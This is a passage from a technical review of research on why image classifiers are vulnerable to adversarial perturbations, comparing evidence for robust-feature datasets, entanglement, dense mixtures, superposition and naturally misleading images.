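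They attribute the false robustness to overconfidence. If a network gives the correct class probability p, the gradient of its loss is proportional to 1 − p. With two classes, if the correct one scores 20 higher, 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and rounding errors can hide the direction an attacker needs. The networks were extremely confident on nearly all test images, and the gradient shrank toward zero on the images they classified correctly.

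Tsilivis and colleagues also built a dataset by optimising the training images directly for accuracy under attack. The small convolutional network trained on it scored 67.0% under PGD, compared with 31.5% for the same network after adversarial training. Under AutoAttack it scored 0.0%, while the adversarially trained network scored 26.2%. The apparent robustness began to rise only after about 250 passes through the data, once the training loss had reached zero, which fits the overconfidence explanation.

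Li, Wang and colleagues at first reported a similar collapse at smaller budgets. For a robust dataset made with an ℓ2-trained network, accuracy was 15.7% under PGD and 3.65% under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the figures were 6.4% and 0.54%, respectively.

A revised version of their paper reports much higher accuracy under AutoAttack and attributes a large part of the difference to random changes made to the images during training. With random crops and flips, accuracy was 19.5% at the ℓ2 budget and 12.4% at the ℓ∞ budget, compared with 8.2% and 4.3% without them. Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without such changes.

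The 19.5% is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD at the same ℓ2 budget, so gradient masking probably had little to do with their result. Their test with the Carlini-Wagner loss supports this, because that loss compares class scores instead of probabilities and so doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. The robust dataset therefore seems to give some real protection against small perturbations.

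The protection doesn't extend to larger perturbations. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, and attacked the networks with targeted PGD under an ℓ∞ budget.

| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial, original images | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
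| Standard, robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |

At 8/255 the robust dataset was no better than the non-robust one. Ordinary PGD was enough to show this, so masking can't have caused the difference between 2.0% and 61.6%.

Training on robust images helped even less with the other training methods. Li, Wang and colleagues tested the models using AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Accuracy for contrastive learning was 0.2% after training on either robust or ordinary images. Masked-image modelling reached 2.7% with robust images and 2.3% with ordinary ones, while diffusion reached 2.5% with robust images and 3.4% with ordinary ones.

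### Why the robustness is lost

Some of the loss occurs because the network is trained on rebuilt images but tested on ordinary ones. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, the network trained by Ilyas and colleagues had 77.3% accuracy under attack on its own training images, 62.5% on new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. Switching from rebuilt to ordinary images therefore lowered accuracy under attack by about 14 points.

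Li, Wang and colleagues propose a more general explanation, in which the weakness lies partly in models and not only in data. On this view, even a network trained on robust features needs something like adversarial training to protect it. They don't say what the weakness in the models is.

Adversarial bugs are an obvious candidate, and Crawford and colleagues tested it with their transfer score, in which a value below 0.10 indicates a bug. If the robust dataset gave a network robust features but left it open to bugs, most successful attacks should have low scores. As before, the figures below are approximate percentages of all images:

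| Budget | Training | Score below 0.10 | Score 0.10 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | Adversarial | 9% | 12% |
| 5/255 | Standard, robust dataset | 28% | 63% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 14% | 24% |
| 8/255 | Standard, robust dataset | 9% | 89% |

At 8/255, bugs explain none of the gap. At 5/255 they explain only about 19 of the 70 points, so the network trained on the robust dataset seems to lose some protection against bugs. On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, that network's accuracy at 8/255 was 12.7%, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training, and only 14.0% of successful attacks on it had low scores.

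Crawford and colleagues conclude that non-robust features re-emerge when a new network learns from the robust dataset. To check this, they used the new network to rebuild the dataset. The rebuilt images looked like their starting pictures rather than their targets, as images in the non-robust dataset do.

This check is suggestive, but it relied on judging the images by eye. It shows that small changes altered the network's hidden features, which would also be true if those changes exploited flaws. A stronger test would be to train another network on the second-generation images. If it classified ordinary photographs well but had no robustness, the images would have to contain useful, fragile patterns.

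The transfer score also has a weakness here because the four comparison networks trained on the robust dataset too. If the rebuilding process left artefacts in the images, all the networks could learn them. Attacks on those artefacts would then transfer and score highly, even if the artefacts never occur in ordinary photographs.

### How fragile features could come back

Crawford and colleagues explain this by arguing that robust features are partly made up of useful non-robust ones, so a dataset can't include robust features without including non-robust ones too. To see how this could happen, suppose two classes differ in all 3,072 values of an image, and each value lies 0.1 from the midpoint between the classes. A classifier that adds up all the values can withstand an ℓ2 perturbation of up to 5.5. Another that uses only 48 of the values also gets every clean image right, but a perturbation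 of 0.7 is enough to fool it. Both classifiers fit the labels equally well. Gao and colleagues similarly argue that an apparently non-robust feature may be a fragment of a robust one.

Fragile patterns could also survive because the rebuilding process fails to remove them completely. The model by Li and Li gives a rough idea of how much would have to survive. In their simulation, the early learning rates were proportional to 8 for the strong signal and 15 for the fifteen weak ones. Reducing each weak signal by a fifth would lower the 15 to

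$$15 \times 0.8^3 \approx 7.7$$

and give the strong signal the early advantage. In that model, leftovers would therefore have to keep more than about four fifths of their original strength to dominate early training. Real networks may behave differently, but this makes fragments of robust features a more likely source than leftovers.

Crawford and colleagues present re-emergence as an alternative to the view that robust features leave some other weakness undefended, but the two explanations are closer than that suggests. Crawford and colleagues also argue that features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset. If standard training can produce fragile features from robust images, then the training method is part of the cause, as Li, Wang and colleagues proposed.

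## What the altered features are, inside the network and to the eye

If robust features are partly made up of fragile ones, as Crawford and colleagues argue, an attack may change small pieces of things that people also see. Some researchers have looked for these pieces in the images. Others think the weakness comes from how a network stores its features. If so, a perturbation may look like noise because it changes many unrelated features at once.

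### Fragments of recognisable patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. It describes these features as entangled with robust ones. The alternative is that they respond to artefacts, which predict the label in a dataset but are unrelated to any recognisable part of the object.

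To test this, the researchers trained networks on perturbed images with the attacker's labels, so that the networks should learn mainly non-robust features. They then rebuilt the test images to match the hidden features of an adversarially trained network, as Ilyas and colleagues did for the robust dataset, so that only robust features should predict the labels. A network should do better than chance on these images only if it had learned more than artefacts, such as fragments of recognisable patterns that it could still detect in them.

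The table gives ranges because the test images were rebuilt with four networks, adversarially trained with ℓ2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. ImageNet-9 contains small photographs of nine groups of animals. With fixed targets, every image in a class gets the same new label, as in the shifted-target dataset.

| Dataset | Targets | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt test images | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
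| CIFAR-10 | Random | 46.8% | 21.4–23.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed | 21.9% | 11.1–14.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet-9 | Random | 49.2% | 24.3–31.4% | 11.1% |
| ImageNet-9 | Fixed | 38.3% | 21.8–24.4% | 11.1% |

The results with random targets are hard to interpret because traces of robust features can leak into the training set, and these traces would help most on the rebuilt images. Through leakage alone, Goh's ten robust features did as well on ordinary CIFAR-10 images as these networks did on rebuilt ones.

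Fixed targets remove this problem because robust features then point to the wrong class. Any score above chance is therefore evidence of entanglement, and could understate the true effect. But on CIFAR-10 the scores are only 1 to 4 points above chance. The network kept 9% to 36% of the advantage over chance it had on ordinary images, compared with 39% to 49% on ImageNet-9.

Class imbalance may also distort the ImageNet-9 figures. The nine groups come from Restricted ImageNet, where more than half of the original classes are dogs. If the test set kept those proportions, a network that ignored the images and predicted "dog" 30% of the time would score about 21%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that some non-robust features are fragments of robust ones, but not that most are.

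### Attacks from slightly robust networks

Entanglement also implies that attacks on a network with a little adversarial training should transfer to more networks than attacks on an ordinary one. One ordinary network might recognise cats mainly by their whiskers and another by their ears, so an attack on the first could miss what the second uses. A network with a little adversarial training can't depend so heavily on any one fragment, so an attack on it has to change more of the pattern.

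Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this on ImageNet. They attacked versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with different ℓ2 budgets, using 1,000 images, each with a random target class. The attack took 300 steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table shows how often other networks assigned the target class to the perturbed images. ViT is a transformer-based image classifier, and CLIP was trained on images with captions instead of class labels.

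| Training budget of the attacked network | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 40.0% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

A random guess would match the target 0.1% of the time, so attacks built on the standard network hardly affected CLIP. A small amount of adversarial training on the attacked network raised success against every network Springer and colleagues tested. Against convolutional networks, success peaked at a training budget of about 0.1 and then fell. They suggest that a very robust network doesn't use many of the fragile features that ordinary networks use, so attacks built on it don't change those features. Against networks that were themselves adversarially trained, success kept rising as the attacked network became more robust, which fits this explanation.

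The training budget behind "slightly robust" is much smaller than the attack's budget. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a perturbation that uses the whole 16/255 budget has an ℓ2 length of about 24, or 240 times the training budget of 0.1. The attack can therefore easily change features that count as robust at the smaller budget.

The position of the peak depends on the attack as well as on the network's features. The results above come from an attack that directly raises the target class's score. With the more common cross-entropy loss, six of the eight convolutional networks were easier to fool with attacks made on a source network trained with a budget of 1 than on one trained with 0.1. Adversarial training may also make a network's gradient less noisy, so that attacks depend less on the quirks of one model. That would improve transfer even if non-robust features were artefacts. The results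 match the prediction, but other explanations could also account for them.

### Sorting features by how much noise they tolerate

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tried to separate the two kinds of feature inside a network. They worked mainly with adversarially trained networks and looked at the channels of the last convolutional layer. For each image, they added random noise to every channel and adjusted the amount of noise by minimising

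$$\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_k\left[\frac{s_k^2}{\sigma_k^2} + \ln\frac{\sigma_k^2}{s_k^2} - 1\right]$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the noise in channel k, and $s_k^2$ is the channel's natural variation. The term after the cross-entropy loss is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more. A channel counts as robust if its noise ends up larger than the largest natural variation of any channel, on the reasoning that the network can still classify the image despite that much noise.

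They then classified images using only one group of channels at a time. These are the results for a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10:

| Channels used | Clean images | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.73% | 44.71% |
| Robust only | 99.87% | 99.38% |
| Non-robust only | 34.82% | 20.64% |

The robust channels do far better than the whole network, which should raise suspicion. The cross-entropy term uses the image's correct label, so the sorting can favour channels that support the right answer for that image. The formula makes this likely because its penalty pulls each channel's noise toward that channel's own natural variation, which can't exceed the threshold. At a minimum of the loss, a channel can therefore pass the threshold only if adding more noise to it makes the correct label more likely. The choice of channels could also encode the label, since choosing among the 512 channels in this VGG-16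 layer can convey up to 512 bits, and identifying one of ten classes takes only 3.32.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the channels on attacked images. When a PGD attack had succeeded, the network predicted the attacker's label from the non-robust channels alone 93.4% of the time. They conclude that non-robust features are the main cause of adversarial examples. But if the sorting again used the correct label, it would tend to put evidence for that label in the robust group and evidence for the attacker's label in the non-robust group.

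Their own attack casts more doubt on the division between robust and non-robust channels. It lowered the VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4% when designed to strengthen the gradient through the non-robust channels, and to 35.9% when aimed at the robust ones. Both figures are below the 40.3% left by the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, so an attacker can exploit the supposedly robust channels too. It would be much fairer to choose one fixed set of channels on the training data and then test it on new images without using their labels.

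### Shapes that appear after averaging

A perturbation made against one network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that it contains recognisable but incomplete shapes, hidden by noise specific to that network. They took 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes and attacked 270 networks with ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph. They averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph. If the noise were fully independent, averaging would reduce it by a factor of about 52.

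The averaged perturbations from untargeted attacks looked like faint negatives of the original objects. A perturbation of a shark photograph, for example, showed the outline of a shark. Menn, Feng and Lee call this masking, because adding the negative lowers the contrast of the features that identify the object.

The researchers showed people the averaged perturbations from an iterative attack similar to PGD and asked them to choose among the 20 classes. After dropping the highest and lowest score in each group, the researchers found that people were right 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% for guessing. A VGG-16 that was not among the 270 networks recognised 56.0% of these perturbations, and 38.0% of those from DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. For perturbations made against a single network, the VGG-16's accuracy was between 4.5% and 5.5%.

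By Fano's inequality, the people's answers contained at least 2.8 of a possible 4.3 bits about the original class, and the VGG-16's between 0.7 and 1.5 bits. The original class is the one the attack moves away from, whereas in the relabelling experiments the perturbations carried information about the class the attack moves toward. The VGG-16's failure on single perturbations shows that a network trained on photographs can't identify the class from them, but they may still contain information about it.

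The averaged perturbations were also effective attacks. Menn, Feng and Lee rescaled every perturbation so that it raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Added to the image | Average accuracy of the test networks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.8% |
| Random noise | 81.8% |
| Perturbation from one other network | 63.3% |
| Averaged perturbation | 13.2% |

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) then used hand-drawn outlines to split each perturbation into the part covering the object and the part covering the background. The object part alone lowered accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. The background part alone left it between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was larger.

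Averaging perturbations from 270 networks keeps what they have in common and removes whatever is specific to one, so the average can't fully explain an attack on a single network. A ResNet-50 scored 13.0% on images with the averaged perturbation and 0.0% on images with its own, so the parts that averaging removes can matter too. The object's shape in the averaged perturbation is also less surprising than it looks, because an attack that lowers the score for "shark" will change the pixels where the shark is.

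Targeted attacks are a better test because they have to add something. Menn and colleagues found such additions, which they call generation. When the target for a Siamese cat was "tiger", the averaged perturbation made the fur more orange and the stripes stronger, and when the target for a hen was "cock", it made the crest larger and redder. Both pairs are similar classes. When the classes are very different, such as a car and a snake, each network can make the change in its own way, so the features tend to cancel out in the average.

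They suggest that recognisable features help explain why networks can learn from relabelled adversarial images. That is plausible for a cat labelled "tiger", but most of the relabelled images involve less similar classes, for which they have not found such features. A recognisable feature can also be fragile. A person can still see a shark after a shift of 0.02 per pixel, so a network that no longer detects it must depend on fine differences in a pattern that people see more broadly, a dependence that entanglement would produce.

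### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, place the fragile part in the network's weights. In their model, each input combines a few hidden components out of a large number:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

The columns of M are the components, such as particular edges or textures. The vector z gives how strongly each component appears, with most entries zero, and ξ is noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all the entries of z, so every component counts as evidence for one class or the other.

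"Feature Purification: How Adversarial Training Performs Robust Deep Learning" proves that ordinary training teaches each neuron in a two-layer network to respond mainly to useful components of the input. But each training step also adds a little of whatever correlates with the label on average. These additions build up into a small response to almost every component, which the paper calls a dense mixture.

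This is dangerous because a small perturbation along the mixture can shift a neuron far more than an ordinary input does through the mixture. Suppose, for example, that a neuron has a weight of 1 on its main component and 0.003 on each of about 10,000 others, all at right angles to one another. The mixture has a length of 0.3. An ordinary input of length 1, with only a few active components of random sign, shifts the neuron by about 0.003 through the mixture. A perturbation of length 0.2 along the mixture shifts it by 0.06, twenty times as much. Because all the neurons' mixtures come from the same average of the data, one perturbation can shift many neurons together. It can also transfer to other networks, since the mixture doesn't depend on a network's random starting weights.

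In this model, ordinary training produces a network with almost perfect accuracy on clean inputs and almost none under attack, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training makes the same kind of network robust by removing the mixtures, while leaving most of each neuron's weights alone. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification. A linear classifier can't become robust this way because, unlike a neuron with a threshold, it can't ignore weak signals.

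The mixture predicts the label because training builds it from correlations with the label. It is therefore a useful, non-robust feature, as Ilyas and colleagues define the term. It also resembles the weighted sum of training images that a linear teacher passes on to its student in the relabelling experiment.

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for the same process in an AlexNet and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. They continued training each network on adversarial examples and compared every neuron's weights before and after. The ResNet-34's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to more than 42%, yet most neurons' weights still pointed in a similar direction. However, their suggested threshold for similarity, a cosine of 0.8, allows a lot of change. At that threshold, the new weights are at a 37-degree angle to the old ones, and their component perpendicular to the old weights is 60% of their total length.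 The adversarial training also started from the ordinary network's weights, so some similarity was inevitable. Adversarial training from new random weights would show whether robust networks learn the same features when they don't start from the old weights.

### Features that share dimensions

Superposition is another possible source of weakness inside the network. A layer with 512 numbers can store only 512 features at right angles to one another. But if few features are active at a time, the layer can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others:

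$$\text{reading}_j = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is how active feature i is, and $v_i$ is its direction. The sum is called interference.

Suppose 400 other features each overlap with the feature for "cat" by 0.1. An image that fully activates four of them shifts the "cat" reading by at most 0.4, and those four activations have a combined length of 2. If an attacker can activate every feature equally easily and spreads a length of 2 evenly over all 400, the reading rises by 4. Putting the same length into the "cat" feature itself would raise it by only 2. The attacker therefore does better by changing hundreds of features unrelated to cats, and the result would look like noise.

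*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became easier to attack as they stored more features per dimension, but drew only tentative conclusions about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, though it dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension and, in the networks they compared in detail, roughly halved the average interference between features.

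For real images, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than that of an ordinary one. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But Terzi and colleagues had found that adversarial training reduces the information a network uses about its input, and a layer that represents less detail should be easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

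They also counted the active features on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under FGSM, a one-step attack. The rise under PGD fits the idea that the attack uses many features, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also find many active features in any unusual input. Noise of matched size would be a useful control.

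Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could check the correct answer after every attack. Each input lists evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer that is usually smaller than the number of classes. For a linear network, the best perturbation for changing class j into class k is proportional to

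$$W^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

where W maps the input to the small layer and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD's perturbations matched this direction closely, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. That is close to inevitable, because PGD follows the gradient and this is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. A more telling result came from giving the layer one dimension per class. The network then stored the classes at right angles to one another, and 1,000 attacks produced no successful adversarial example.

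Changing which classes occurred together also changed how often attacks transferred between networks. When the evidence for different classes occurred independently, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes regularly appeared together in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the classes followed a pattern of co-occurrence, the networks learned almost the same arrangement and 98% transferred. These attacks work partly by changing the evidence for classes that are neither the correct one nor the target. Networks can therefore share a weakness in how they store features, and someone running a transfer test could mistake that weakness for a shared pattern of the target class.

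For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a small layer before the final classification step of a ViT. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect the scores of all the other classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions in the layer, but 0.16 with ten, one per class. Some of this decline comes from the measurement, because any successful attack has to move the layer's activity toward the target, and in two dimensions there is little room to move in any other direction as well. The correlation describes the form of the attack, not how easily the network is fooled.

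Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have far more than ten dimensions at this point in the network, but they may not use them all. When Stevinson and colleagues removed the small layer and strengthened weight decay, which penalises large weights, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but may not be necessary for it.

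Evidence that single neurons in language models are easy to interpret doesn't rule out superposition. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computation with as few active parts as sparse autoencoders do. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, from superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Neurons that each respond to one concept can still write to a smaller shared set of numbers, where their signals overlap. Llama 3 8B, for example, computes scores for more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers. Interpretable neurons would therefore weaken the claim that interference happens within the neurons, but it could still happen elsewhere. We also can't infer much about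 image classifiers from this evidence until someone attacks a network and traces which neurons the perturbation changes.

### Ordinary images that mislead a network

Fragile patterns may also cause mistakes when there is no attacker. *Natural Jammers* argues that this happens with the 4.3% of ImageNet photographs that only the adversarially trained network got right. Zhang and colleagues call these images jammed, and their share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3% across 17 comparisons with different architectures and training budgets.

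To test whether the fine detail misleads a network by itself, Zhang and colleagues combined the fine detail of a jammed image with the coarse content of an image that both networks had classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, little more than the 0.1% expected from picking one of 1,000 classes at random. They conclude that fine detail misleads only when it lines up with the coarse structure around it, which they call spectral-spatial locking.

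This counts against the idea that non-robust features are free-standing artefacts, which should work on almost any image. It fits entanglement better, since whiskers are more convincing on a face. But the test made it hard for the fine detail to have an effect, because the coarse content came from images that the ordinary network already recognised well.

The set of jammed images also changed easily. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 of the 2,140 images from the set and added 873 new ones. Different architectures had mostly different jammed images, with an overlap usually below 15%. Zhang and colleagues see this as a stable amount of vulnerability that moves from image to image. More simply, many of these images may lie close to a boundary between classes, where any small change can alter the answer. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds would also disagree on some images.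 Comparing the share that the second gets right and the first gets wrong with the 4.3% would show how much of that figure needs an explanation based on robustness.

### Telling the proposals apart

Most of these proposals can be true together. Entanglement describes which patterns in an image are fragile, while dense mixtures and superposition describe how a network comes to respond to them too strongly. For example, a cat's whiskers could be a fragile pattern that the network also stores in a direction overlapping with unrelated features, and an attacker could exploit both the fragility and the overlap. The proposals' predictions differ if one of them is the main cause.

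| Main cause | If the network had room to store every feature separately | What a perturbation toward "tiger" would mostly change |
|---|---|---|
| Entanglement | Still vulnerable | Small parts of tiger patterns |
| Dense mixtures | Still vulnerable | Many features at once, each slightly predictive |
| Superposition | Much less vulnerable | Many features, mostly unrelated to tigers |

The toy models give conflicting results on the middle column. Attacks disappeared in Stevinson and colleagues' task once every class had its own dimension, but Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stayed vulnerable even though their components were all at right angles. The tasks probably explain the difference. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, adding up weak evidence from every component gives the right label, so training rewards a mixture. In the other task, only the class with the most evidence matters, so a mixture would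 help little. Running both kinds of network on the same data, with the same number of dimensions, would show which result carries over.

For real images, the right-hand column is easier to test. Researchers could use a sparse autoencoder to list the features that a perturbation toward "tiger" activates in one network, then check which are also active on clean photographs of tigers. Gorton and Lewis counted the features an attack activates, but a count doesn't show what those features are. Averaging over many networks wouldn't work for this test either, because it removes interference that is specific to one network.

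The relabelling experiment could then use two new networks, both trained with shifted targets, one on perturbations restricted to the tiger-related features and the other on perturbations restricted to the unrelated ones. If only the tiger-related features helped a new network recognise real tigers, interference could still explain why the original network was easy to fool, but not why new networks learn from its perturbations.
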